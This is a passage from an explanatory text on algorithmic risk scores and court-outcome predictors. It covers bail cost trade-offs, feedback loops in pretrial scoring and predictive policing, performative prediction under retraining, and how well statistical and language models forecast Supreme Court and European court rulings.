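Bold marks the option with the lower cost. Counting the cost of rearrests only after release is equivalent to relying on a risk score. It favors bail for both sets, even though bail prevents no rearrests in the second. When a rearrest after bail also costs 1, bail is worthwhile only for the first set. The general rule at this stage is to set bail if it lowers the chance of rearrest by more than the cost of bail, here 10 percentage points.

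*Regret* is an added cost for having missed a better option. In the example, the court adds 0.1 for each person who gets bail but would have stayed out of trouble if released. The 60 such people in the first set add 0.06 to the average cost of bail, which makes it slightly higher than the average cost of release. In their calculations, Imai and colleagues also allow regret over releasing somebody who would have had no rearrest under bail. Adding that at the same rate makes bail the lower-cost option again for the first set. This added cost is hard to justify for the 55 safe defendants, who would have stayed out of trouble either way, but the restriction on costs does not allow an exception for them.

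The method also needs an accurate estimate of the rearrest rate under each option. Imai and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the judge's decision and the defendant's later conduct. The raw Utah figures show why this assumption matters. Among defendants with a release recommendation whose judge did not see the PSA, police rearrested 9.8% of those released and 14.0% of those who got cash bail. Bail may have increased rearrests, or judges may have set it for people who were riskier in ways the PSA does not measure.

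The assumption is fairly plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained the files that the judges used to make their decisions. Imai and colleagues used a language model to convert the officers' sworn accounts into numerical summaries so that they could compare similar cases. The method could still fail if the summaries lost a detail that influenced the judges, and it would be less reliable where judges hold hearings. The data also cannot show what would happen if judges released defendants of a kind for whom they always set bail.

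A more basic objection is that somebody has to choose the costs. In the table, a regret of 0.1 was enough to reverse the decision for 100 people. In Utah, Imai and colleagues found that whether judges did better with the PSA also depended on the costs assigned to bail, rearrest and regret. They say decision-makers should set the costs according to their own values, but leave how to elicit those values to future work.

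A court that uses a risk score still makes this choice, because any threshold for bail implies how much weight rearrest and the burden of bail should each get. The court may set those weights without noticing. Raji and colleagues make a similar point about the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that ranks homeless people for housing. It estimates how likely someone is to return to homelessness within two years without extra support, so it prioritizes people by need rather than by how much they would benefit. There is a good case for helping the worst-off first, and need is easier to estimate than benefit. But many places adopted the questionnaire after the federal government required them to have some formal system for setting priorities, not because they had decided whether need or benefit should come first.

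The choice is easier to debate in units such as days in jail and missed court dates. Albright (2022) studied a program that automatically released some defendants without money bail. The program cut detention by more than 25 person-years annually, had no detectable effect on rearrest and led to about 364 more missed court dates. She calculates that it was worthwhile if one missed court date does less harm than 26 days in jail. A committee drawing up a release conditions matrix could debate that comparison in public, and a defendant could understand it.

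## Feedback loops over time

A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which decisions shaped by a model produce the data used for its later predictions. It can arise from a person's own record, for example when jail time before trial leads to a conviction that raises the person's next score. It can arise from the choice of whom to investigate, because an agency finds errors only in the claims it checks. It can also arise from retraining, when developers update a model with outcomes that its earlier predictions influenced.

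Fybish and Susnjak describe a longer classification that adds people who change their behavior to get a better score. This matters less for a tool like the PSA, because a defendant can't change his age or past convictions.

### A person's record

The PSA counts past convictions, missed court dates and sentences to incarceration, so a court's decisions in one case can raise a defendant's scores in the next. Suppose police arrest a 41-year-old man with no record for theft. He gets the lowest score for both missed court and new arrest, but the judge sets bail that he can't pay. After three weeks in jail, he pleads guilty to a misdemeanor and gets a 30-day sentence. If police arrest him for theft again, the conviction adds one point to his total for missed court, and the conviction and sentence together add three to his total for new arrest. His scores rise to 2 for missed court and 3 for new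 arrest. By New Mexico's figures, his estimated chance of a new arrest or charge rises from about 8% to 20%.

Whether the higher score is misleading depends on why he pleaded guilty. If a jury would have convicted him, the conviction reflects something he did. If he pleaded guilty only to get out of jail, the increase comes from the first judge's bail decision. Being in jail may also have made him lose his job and become more likely to reoffend. The higher score would then be accurate, but the court would have caused part of the risk.

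The Philadelphia, Miami and New York studies provide good evidence for the first link in this loop, from jail to a worse record. *Locked up and awaiting trial* (2025) adds to it with data from three jail systems in two states. It found that spending a week or more in jail raised the odds of a missed court date or an arrest by roughly 50%, and the odds of a conviction by 36%. The next link, from a worse record to a higher score, can be calculated directly because the PSA's points are public. The trials in Dane County and Utah showed that the last link, from a higher score to a harsher decision, exists but is weak.

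A rough calculation suggests that the score adds little to the loop. In Philadelphia and Miami, detaining 100 more people led to about 14 more guilty findings. If police arrest half of those 14 people again, and the higher score changes the judge's decision for one in five of those arrested (about twice the effect in either PSA trial), the original 100 detentions cause one or two more detentions. Using New York's figure of 35 extra sentences of incarceration instead of the 14 guilty findings, they cause three or four. Judges also read the criminal record, so most of this loop would exist without a model.

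The loop could be stronger for people arrested many times. Laufer (*Compounding Injustice*, 2020) found in Philadelphia court records that incarceration was followed by more convictions, even after he controlled for the usual predictors of risk. He then modeled a series of risk assessments as a *Pólya urn*. In the standard version, somebody draws a colored ball and puts it back with another of the same color, so early draws affect all the later ones. The Philadelphia result may reflect risks that the records don't show, and Stevenson and Doleac found the opposite effect in Virginia. Researchers have observed the separate steps of this loop, but they have only modeled its growth over many arrests.

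### Whom to investigate

Suppose a benefits agency can carry out 100 investigations a year. It divides claimants into two groups of equal size, north and south of a river, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an error. In the first year, for no good reason, the agency investigates 60 claims in the north and 40 in the south. Ignoring chance, it finds 6 errors in the north and 4 in the south. The effect on later years depends on how the agency uses these figures.

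| How the agency divides the next 100 investigations | North and south, year 2 | Errors found, year 2 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the errors found | 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 | Same split for ever |
| All to the group with more errors found | 100 and 0 | 10 and 0 | Same split for ever |
| In proportion to errors per investigation | 50 and 50 | 5 and 5 | Same split for ever |

Under the first rule, the north accounts for 60% of the errors found every year, which seems to confirm that the agency was right to look harder there. Under the second, the agency finds no errors in the south because it doesn't check there. The agency finds ten errors a year under all three rules, so the total doesn't reveal a problem. Only the third rule corrects the original mistake, because it divides the errors found by the number of investigations. It doesn't work if the agency has already stopped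 checking the south, because an error rate can't be calculated without investigations.

The first rule exaggerates even a small real difference in error rates. If the south's error rate is 11% and the north's is 10%, the agency finds 4.4 errors in the south and 6 in the north, so the south's share of investigations rises to 42%. Its share keeps rising each year, passing half after five years and 90% after 28. Dividing investigations in proportion to errors found per investigation would give the south 52%.

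*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result for police patrols. In its model, an officer chooses between two areas each day by drawing a colored ball from an urn, and adds a ball of the same color if he finds a crime. If the areas have equal crime rates, how he divides his time in the long run depends on the starting mix of balls and luck, and he never learns from the data that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, he eventually goes only to the second area.

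Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from the area that police visit more. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the department ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the benefits example, the agency would keep 40% of the north's six errors and 60% of the south's four. This leaves 2.4 errors in each group, which matches their equal error rates.

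### Predictive policing, simulated and real

*Predictive policing* software, which uses past crime records to choose where officers should patrol, is the best-studied case of this loop, although most of the early evidence came from simulations. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold such software, on drug crime data from Oakland, California, without any police acting on its predictions. According to The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that the simulated patrols would have discovered, the algorithm kept sending the patrols back to the same places.

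Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model on the same data, comparing an area with 609 recorded incidents to one with 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation ended up giving it all of them. Discarding records in the way described above brought the division close to the correct one.

PredPol's defenders reasonably objected that police departments mostly use such software for burglary, robbery and other crimes that victims report, so officers' own discoveries matter less. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But those reports concerned drug crimes, which seldom have a victim who calls the police. Ensign and colleagues found that including residents' reports weakened the loop but didn't remove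 it.

Crime reports can also be skewed without a feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study based on Bogotá in which models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with high recorded crime. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. When they trained it on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the loop tended to send a larger share of officers to white neighborhoods, unlike in Oakland. Both results depend on assumptions about how often patrols discover crime. Together they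 suggest that a city can't assume another city's simulation applies to it.

Field measurements are scarcer. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large US jurisdiction where PredPol gave officers a map of the 24 riskiest 500-foot squares in each district. In November 2019, PredPol added two more kinds of burglary to its predictions, which changed the squares on the map. It kept calculating the old squares without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare squares of similar risk that did and did not appear on the map.

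In the squares on the map, serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30%, or about three crimes per 1,000 squares per shift. Calls reporting gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, as much as the average number of such calls. Gunshot calls and most of the serious crimes were inputs to PredPol, so the fall in crime would make police less likely to return to a square, and the rise in calls would make them more likely to. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes are used in the prediction. Because serious crime fell by more than gunshot calls rose, patrols in this jurisdiction probably weakened the loop overall.

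The chosen squares also changed often. Over about nine months, the original method chose 1,924 different squares, 48% of them on fewer than six day shifts and 94% on 100 or fewer. A runaway loop would not produce this pattern, though officers could still have been returning to the same neighborhoods through different squares.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports an earlier trial in Los Angeles in which officers were randomly given a map made by either an algorithm or a human analyst each day. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares, but about the same number or fewer per recorded crime, and the racial mix of arrests didn't differ significantly. One limitation is that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. A bigger one is that the trial switched between maps from day to day, so it could not detect a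 loop that builds up over years. It also compared the algorithm only with analysts, whose choices might have been biased too.

Patrols clearly change the data that a model later receives. If a department used all arrests as an input, the increase in arrests in Los Angeles would send officers back to the same squares, but runaway concentration of patrols has appeared only in simulations.

### Retraining and stable points

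Retraining can create a loop even when an agency observes every outcome. Suppose 20% of defendants in a county miss court when judges have no model. Judges respond to higher predictions with more cash bail, which makes people more likely to miss court, so the actual rate is 20% plus half of the predicted rate. Each year the developers train a new model on the latest results.

| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate while in use |
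|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 35% |
| Third | 35% | 37.5% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 38.75% |
| Final | 40% | 40% |

The gap between the model's prediction and 40% halves with each retraining, so after five retrainings the prediction is within one point of 40%. At 40%, the model is perfectly calibrated and retraining no longer changes it. A validation study would find that the model had improved, because the first version underestimated the rate by ten points. But the share of defendants who miss court has doubled, and the model has caused the whole increase.

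*Performative prediction* is the mathematical study of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out its basic framework. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model. If *θ* stands for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average error on data produced under the previous model:

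*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimizes the average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*), with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

Here *Z* is a case with its outcome, and *ℓ* measures the model's error on that case. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. In the example, 40% is the only stable point.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

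*ε* < *γ*/*β*

The number *ε* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The number *γ* measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the error can change. For a prediction graded by squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is less than 1. In the example, raising the prediction by ten points raises the actual rate by five, so *ε* is 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that each retraining leaves the model at most *εβ*/*γ* times as far from the stable point as before. In the example this limit is one half, and the distance does halve each time.

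Retraining may never settle if the model's influence isn't limited enough. Suppose a court sends reminders only when the predicted rate of missed dates is at least 50%, and everybody attends with a reminder but nobody attends without one. If the model predicts 0%, the court sends no reminders and everybody misses court. The retrained model then predicts 100%, so everybody gets a reminder and attends. The next model predicts 0% again, and the cycle repeats. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that convergence is guaranteed only if all the assumptions hold, including those about the shape of the error.

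A stable model may not have the lowest error once its own influence on outcomes is counted. In the 20% example, the lowest-error model predicts 0%. The actual rate is then 20% and the average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the stable point. Minimizing error protects defendants in this case, but it can also harm them. Suppose two groups have rates of 60% and 40% without a model, and a prediction moves each rate by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. By Perdomo and colleagues' formulas, the stable predictions are about 63% and 37%, but the predictions with the lowest error are 70% and 30%. These exaggerated predictions push the groups' actual rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Neither stability nor lowest error accounts for whether missing court is bad for people.

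An agency may be able to recover the original rate from its own history. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies cases where the outcome is a fixed part plus a multiple of the prediction, as in the example. Three successive models are enough to separate the fixed part from the multiple. The predictions rose by ten points and then by five, so the multiple is one half. Subtracting half of the first model's 20% from the second model's 30% gives a rate of 20% without a model. The method fails if something else changes in the meantime, such as the court's policy on reminders.

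Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when the model's influence is very strong. In the example, a penalty of the right size would hold the prediction at 20%, and the actual rate would be 30%. The model would fail a calibration test, but fewer people would miss court than at the stable point.

The retraining loop in court is still theoretical. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on a simulated lender, using real credit data but modeling how applicants would react. The score's influence in bail cases is probably far below one half. In the earlier example, cash bail raised the rate of missed court dates among high scorers from 40% to 52%. If the score led judges to set bail for one more high scorer in ten, the rate would rise only to 41.2%, and retraining on that result would hardly change the score. A score would have much more influence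 at an agency that automatically stopped payments to everyone above a threshold, so that agency would have more reason to worry about the loop.

### Tools that stay fixed

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has no feedback loop through retraining because its points don't change as new results arrive. Researchers chose the points once, from a single set of cases. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), they left out about half of the cases they had collected because people had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. Local studies such as *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* test the existing points on new cases, but the results don't feed back into the tool unless officials change it in response.

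Keeping the formula's points fixed doesn't prevent the other loops. The defendant who pleaded guilty to get out of jail still gets a higher score. A county can also reintroduce a mild form of retraining if it replaces the developers' success rates, which it prints beside the scores, with rates from its own defendants, because those partly reflect its own judges' decisions. In the 20% example, updating the printed percentage every year would lead to 40%, just as updating the model would.

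Freezing a tool also has drawbacks. Its estimates become outdated when courts improve, as Raji and colleagues warn, and its errors go uncorrected. A sensible compromise is to update the tool occasionally, using data collected in a way that limits the tool's influence on the data.

### Random audits

A *random audit* investigates cases chosen by chance, whatever their scores. It keeps every group in the data and gives an error rate undistorted by the agency's earlier suspicions. Ensign and colleagues note that if an officer went to a random area every day, there would be no feedback loop and the records would converge to the true rates. An agency that doesn't want to choose all its cases this way can give every claim some known chance of investigation and weight the results accordingly. If it investigates one in twenty low-scoring claims, each error it finds among them counts as twenty.

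Random audits find fewer errors in the short run than audits of flagged claims. Suppose 30% of the claims that a model flags contain an error, compared with 10% of all claims. An agency that uses 100 investigations a year on flagged claims finds 30 errors. If it uses 20 of them on random claims, it finds about 26, but it also gradually learns what the model misses. After five years it has 100 random audits, and if 10 of them found an error, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. Small agencies would need to pool their results. The agency should also keep paying people during an audit, because stopping the payments of randomly chosen claimants would harm people whom nobody suspected and could cause the missed interviews described earlier.

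Random audits address feedback from the choice of whom to investigate, but not feedback through a person's record, and they only partly address feedback from retraining. An auditor can discover whether a claim is sound today, but not whether it would have been sound if the model had never influenced the case. A court can learn that by withholding the score in a random share of cases, as the Utah trial did in half of its cases. In the 20% example, about 20% of defendants without a score would miss court, compared with 40% of those with one, and this gap would reveal the feedback loop that a calibration test missed.

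*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes running a randomized test even earlier, while an agency is still collecting data and has not yet trained a model. It also warns that some settings would require impractically many cases, because smaller effects take more cases to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in missed court dates from 20% to 30% takes about 300 defendants in each group, while detecting a rise from 40% to 41.2% takes about 26,000.

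## Models that forecast court rulings

To build an outcome predictor, a developer first chooses a simple version of the ruling as the label, such as whether the US Supreme Court will reverse or affirm a lower court's decision. She then decides when the forecast must be ready, for example at the end of oral argument, and collects only documents that existed by then. The model learns which features of past cases went with which rulings, and she tests it on later cases.

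The test cases have to be later than the cases the model was trained on. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, points out that cases in the same term share influences such as the political mood and relations among the justices. If a developer split cases from all years at random between training and testing, the model could learn a term's mood from some of its cases and apply it to the others, which no real forecaster could do.

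Selective labels are a problem here too, because a case that settles has no ruling. George Priest and Benjamin Klein hypothesized in 1984 that parties tend to settle lopsided cases and litigate uncertain ones. A lawyer who uses a model to assess a new dispute therefore gets an estimate based mostly on disputes that did not settle.

### Early models and the baseline

Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared an algorithm's predictions for the Supreme Court's 2002 term with those of 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The algorithm used six facts about each case, including the issue, the type of party on each side and the court it came from. According to Stiglitz, it predicted 75% of cases correctly. The experts got 59% right individually and 66% when the researchers combined their votes.

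In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used the text of published judgments to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 584 cases, and were right 79% of the time. A year later Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman applied a random forest to nearly two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions, always testing it on cases later than those it was trained on. They correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of individual votes.

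The Supreme Court figures mean little without a baseline. The Court chooses which cases to hear and tends to pick those it is inclined to reverse, so always predicting reversal would have been correct in 73% of cases in the 2024 term. When Stiglitz reran Katz and colleagues' method on that term, using only the information available at oral argument, it was also correct in 73% of cases.

### The 2024 Supreme Court term

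Stiglitz's own model uses lower-court decisions, briefs and transcripts of oral argument. Language models condensed these documents into a structured summary of each case, including how often each justice questioned each side. Stiglitz then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms to estimate the chance that each justice would vote to reverse. Repeated random draws based on those chances gave the probability of each possible result in a case. Stiglitz tested the model on the 2024 term.

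| 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, rerun | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd | 81% | 76% |

The crowd consists of players of FantasySCOTUS, an online game of predicting each justice's vote. It predicted votes more accurately than the model but case outcomes less accurately. This is possible because one wrong vote in a 5–4 case can mean the wrong winner, while a forecaster can get four votes wrong in a 9–0 case and still name the right one.

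The model's lead is small. It got 46 of 56 cases right, compared with 42 of 55 for the crowd and 41 of 56 for always predicting reversal. With so few cases, the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) reports that the crowd's accuracy fell almost seven points from the previous term, from 83% to 76%, which is more than the six points separating it from the model. However, the model had a harder task, because it had to make its predictions by the end of oral argument, while players could read the commentary and wait until just before the ruling.

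Most of the model's errors were in cases where the Court affirmed. It correctly predicted only 7 of the 15 affirmances, and only one of the six unanimous ones. Stiglitz suggests that when a case gives only a weak signal, the model predicts reversal because the Court usually reverses. This is a sensible way to maximize accuracy, but it makes the model least useful to a party hoping the Court will affirm.

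The model's stated probabilities were fairly reliable, differing from the actual frequency of votes to reverse by about six percentage points on average. Stiglitz also reports a *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, where 0 is perfect. The model scored 0.17 on votes, compared with 0.35 for a forecaster who was always certain of reversal. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal is a fairer comparison and would score 0.23. On whole cases, the model scored 0.16, while giving every case a 73% chance of reversal would score about 0.20. The probabilities therefore contain some information about individual cases, but not a great deal.

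The model's accuracy varied by justice and subject. It got 86% of Justice Sotomayor's and Justice Jackson's votes right, but only 67% of Justice Alito's. It correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court usually issues its most controversial rulings, probably because many of those cases split the justices along familiar ideological lines. It got only six of the ten criminal procedure cases right, though ten cases are too few to tell much about its accuracy in that field.

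Memorization is less of a concern in this test because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the term began. However, if any of the language models that condensed the briefs had trained on news of the rulings, its summaries might have contained hints of the results.

### General-purpose language models

Fine-tuning may not be necessary. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues that simply prompted several general models to predict cases from the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, slightly fewer than the human crowd did that term.

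A later test was less encouraging. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case of the 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices came from relying on the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analyzing the case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. All four models were released before the term began, so their correct predictions can't have come from memorized rulings. Newer models may do better.

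After oral argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, about police use of cellphone location data, The National Law Review published predictions from three commercial legal AI products. All three expected the Court to reverse the decision against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court later held, by 6–3, that obtaining the records was a search, which favored him on the main question. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, notes that the Associated Press had drawn the opposite conclusion from the argument. This counts only very slightly in the software's favor, because someone who always predicts reversal would have made the same call.

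In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to decide 22 recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It was right in 17 or 18 of them, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 17. The model was given the facts as the Court had written them and a list of the precedents the Court went on to cite, which no lawyer has before a ruling. Perhaps half of the cases were also old enough to have been in its training data.

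Raina and colleagues had three law students rate how thorough the model's written analysis was. The ratings averaged 4.27 out of 5 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones, so a lawyer can't tell from a thorough explanation whether the forecast is likely to be correct.

### Forecasting a ruling or identifying a known one

Raina and colleagues took their facts from the finished judgments, as most research in this field does. Masha Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols argue that such work often identifies or classifies an existing result, and that a model is forecasting only if it is restricted to material that predates the judgment. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride later reviewed 171 papers and concluded that only 12 actually predicted court decisions. Those 12 reported much lower accuracy than the others.

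*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) includes a Chinese lease dispute that shows the difference. A landlord claimed 142,082 yuan from a restaurant owner, and they disagreed about when the restaurant had moved out.

| When the text was written | What the model would read | What the model would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hearing | The landlord's evidence that the tenant was still there on July 7, and the tenant's notice giving May 31 as the moving date | Forecasting |
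| In the judge's findings | The tenant had not left before July 7 and owed rent for June | Applying the law to a dispute of fact that the judge has already settled |
| In the ruling | The tenant must pay 35,752 yuan | Reading the answer |

The parties need a forecast at the first stage, when they can still settle. At the second stage, even if a developer deleted every word about the payment, the model's input would still show who had won the argument about the dates.

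Liu and colleagues tested how much a judge's findings help models predict rulings, using 657 Chinese civil cases in which the judge could grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. Given only the claims and the evidence, the two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicted about 51% of results correctly. Given the judge's findings, they got about 56% right. These models are old. The true gap may be larger, because Liu and colleagues had to take their descriptions of the evidence from the judgments too.

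Wording that gives away the outcome is another source of hindsight. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both of which an AI had extracted from the judgment. The best model scored 62 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed and false predictions and gives equal weight to wins, losses and other results. Law PhD students with the same summaries scored about 51.

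The machine's higher score may partly reflect wording that gives away the result. Watson and colleagues used a language model to pick out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to do this, such as "claimant failed to". A model that saw only those phrases scored 56, which was also better than the students.

When Watson and colleagues deleted the phrases and retrained the model, it still scored 61.6, and they conclude that a useful signal survives the cleaning. That may be too optimistic, because the judge chose which facts to mention knowing how the case would end, and deleting phrases doesn't change that choice. The list of phrases is also rough. One of its strongest signs of a win is "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the name of a common type of wage claim, so a lawyer would know it from the start. The experiment shows that models rely on shortcuts when these are available, but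 not how well they would forecast from the documents that the parties file, which researchers can rarely get.

In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues used documents written before the European Court of Human Rights had ruled, and accuracy fell. Watson and colleagues note that part of the fall may have come from missing information rather than the removal of hindsight, because early filings leave out things the judges later learn. Raina and colleagues give an example from a case about printouts mailed to a prisoner. GPT-5.4's answer cast doubt on whether withholding them was lawful under Turkish law. The Court treated the lawfulness as settled because neither side disputed it, but the material given to the model left that out.

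### Forecasts about named judges

If judges differ, a forecast should improve when it accounts for who is deciding. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested this on 18,937 French appeal rulings about whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. French law gives judges a list of factors but no method for weighing them. Models trained on one judge's past rulings beat a general model trained on 20 to 100 times as many examples. The best single-judge models scored 93 out of 100 on a measure similar to Watson and colleagues', compared with 83 for the general model. These models did not work well for other judges.

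Zambrano takes this as evidence that the outcome depends partly on the judge. It probably does, but the information about each case came from the judgments. So a single-judge model may have learned how that judge describes a parent she has already decided to favor, as well as how she decides.

Zambrano replaced the judges' names with codes to comply with French privacy law, which is unusually strict about data on judges. Article 33 of France's justice reform law of March 23, 2019 bars anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Publishing a ranking of French judges by predictability, like Stiglitz's ranking of the justices, would be risky.

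France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban on profiling individual judges. It reasoned that such profiles could lead to pressure on judges, or to litigants choosing a court for its judges, and so distort the way the courts work. The ban still allows people to analyze the rulings of a whole court or forecast a result without using the judge's identity. But it also makes inconsistency between judges harder to expose. Comparing judges is the obvious way to find out whether two families with similar facts got different results because of who heard the case.

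Courts can make forecasting harder without criminal penalties. Stiglitz notes that they could announce the judges on a panel later, leave opinions unsigned or, like the European Court of Justice, publish no dissents. Unsigned opinions and unpublished dissents would keep models from learning how individual judges tend to vote.

### What judges see about similar cases

Few courts show a judge an explicit forecast of her own ruling, but several show her how other judges ruled in similar cases. This serves much the same purpose if she is inclined to rule the same way.

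The US Sentencing Commission, the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines, launched the Judiciary Sentencing Information platform (JSIN) in 2021. A user enters the guideline that applies, the offense level (a number for the seriousness of the crime) and the criminal history category. JSIN returns the number of matching defendants over the past five fiscal years, the share who went to prison, and the average and median length of their prison sentences. The figures leave out defendants who got a sentence reduction for helping prosecutors. The Commission states that the figures are not a recommendation.

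JSIN contains no trained model, only counts and averages, so a judge can easily understand where a figure came from. But a median can influence the sentences used to calculate later medians. Suppose one judge would have given 40 months and another 60, and both move to 50 after seeing a median of 50. Later figures will show more agreement on 50 months, although nobody has learned anything about whether that is the right sentence.

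Guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued in July 2020 requires judges to search for similar past cases in certain situations, such as when no clear rule covers the dispute or when the case is going to their court's adjudication committee, a group of senior judges. Judges must consider the Supreme People's Court's official "guiding cases" and may consult other rulings. Search software suggests similar cases.

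Some courts also use software that warns when a proposed judgment or sentence departs from the usual range. The opinions on AI that China's Supreme People's Court issued in December 2022 encourage such *deviation alerts* as tools for managing the courts, alongside automatic checks for improper conduct and corruption. The opinions also say that AI must never replace a judge's decision and that its output is only for reference. However, an alert that a supervisor can see puts more pressure on a judge than a database she consults privately, since she may have to explain an unusual ruling to somebody with power over her career.

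An alert of this kind flags a difference that may not be a mistake. Kapoor and colleagues see more promise in software that looks for definite errors, such as a program at the US Social Security Administration that detects when a draft denial of benefits fails to address one of the claimant's medical complaints. The program uses only the claim and the draft, so it has all the information it needs, unlike an outcome predictor.

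In February 2020, the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a sentencing tool built by a company that the Sarawak government owns, starting with drug possession and rape cases. The tool compares the facts of a case with past sentences and recommends a punishment, which the court may reject. It therefore uses a forecast of what courts usually do as advice to the judge. Researchers at Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute noted that the developers had removed race from the inputs, but that the tool relied on only five years of cases, from 2014 to 2019. Defense lawyers objected in some of the first cases, arguing that no law authorized the courts to use it.

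## Whether a judge can use a forecast of her own ruling

In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He imagined a "bad man" who cares only about staying out of trouble and pays a lawyer to predict what a court will do to him. An outcome predictor would give this man what he wants from a lawyer.

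The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that defining law as a prediction of court rulings does not work for the judge. An observer can treat a legal rule as a sign of what officials will probably do, but a judge treats it as a reason. She orders a tenant to pay because the lease requires it. If the law were only a prediction of her rulings, she would have to predict her own decision to find out what the law was.

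Lawyers have treated the idea of a judge looking up a forecast of her own ruling as a joke. Josh Blackman, the law professor who started the FantasySCOTUS league, recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that he used to tell reporters Justice Kennedy might check the league to see which way to vote. In March 2026 Justice Alito asked Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who had used Claude to automate a Supreme Court argument, whether the Court should ask Claude to decide his case. People laughed, and Unikowsky said no.

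A forecast could still help a judge indirectly by predicting how most of her colleagues would decide the case. Their likely decision is some evidence of what the law requires, because they know the same law and most of them are competent. She may also think people deserve the same result whichever judge they get. Judges have long read each other's rulings for both reasons.

### What a forecast says about one case

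The economist Daniel Chen and three co-authors have written that a system trained on somebody's past behavior could forecast what that person would decide "absent lapses in rationality". Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, answer that a forecast cannot tell a judge this. Their argument has five steps:

1. The judge wants to know how likely a competent, rational colleague would be to rule a certain way in the case in front of her.
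2. The developer can tell her only how often the predictor was right on a set of past cases. If 80 of its 100 forecasts of a win for the tenant were right, the 80% is a fact about that set.
3. The 80% applies to future cases only if judges go on deciding for the same reasons, the mix of cases stays the same, and the predictor was right for the right reasons.
4. The 80% applies to this particular case only if nothing else that the judge knows about it matters.
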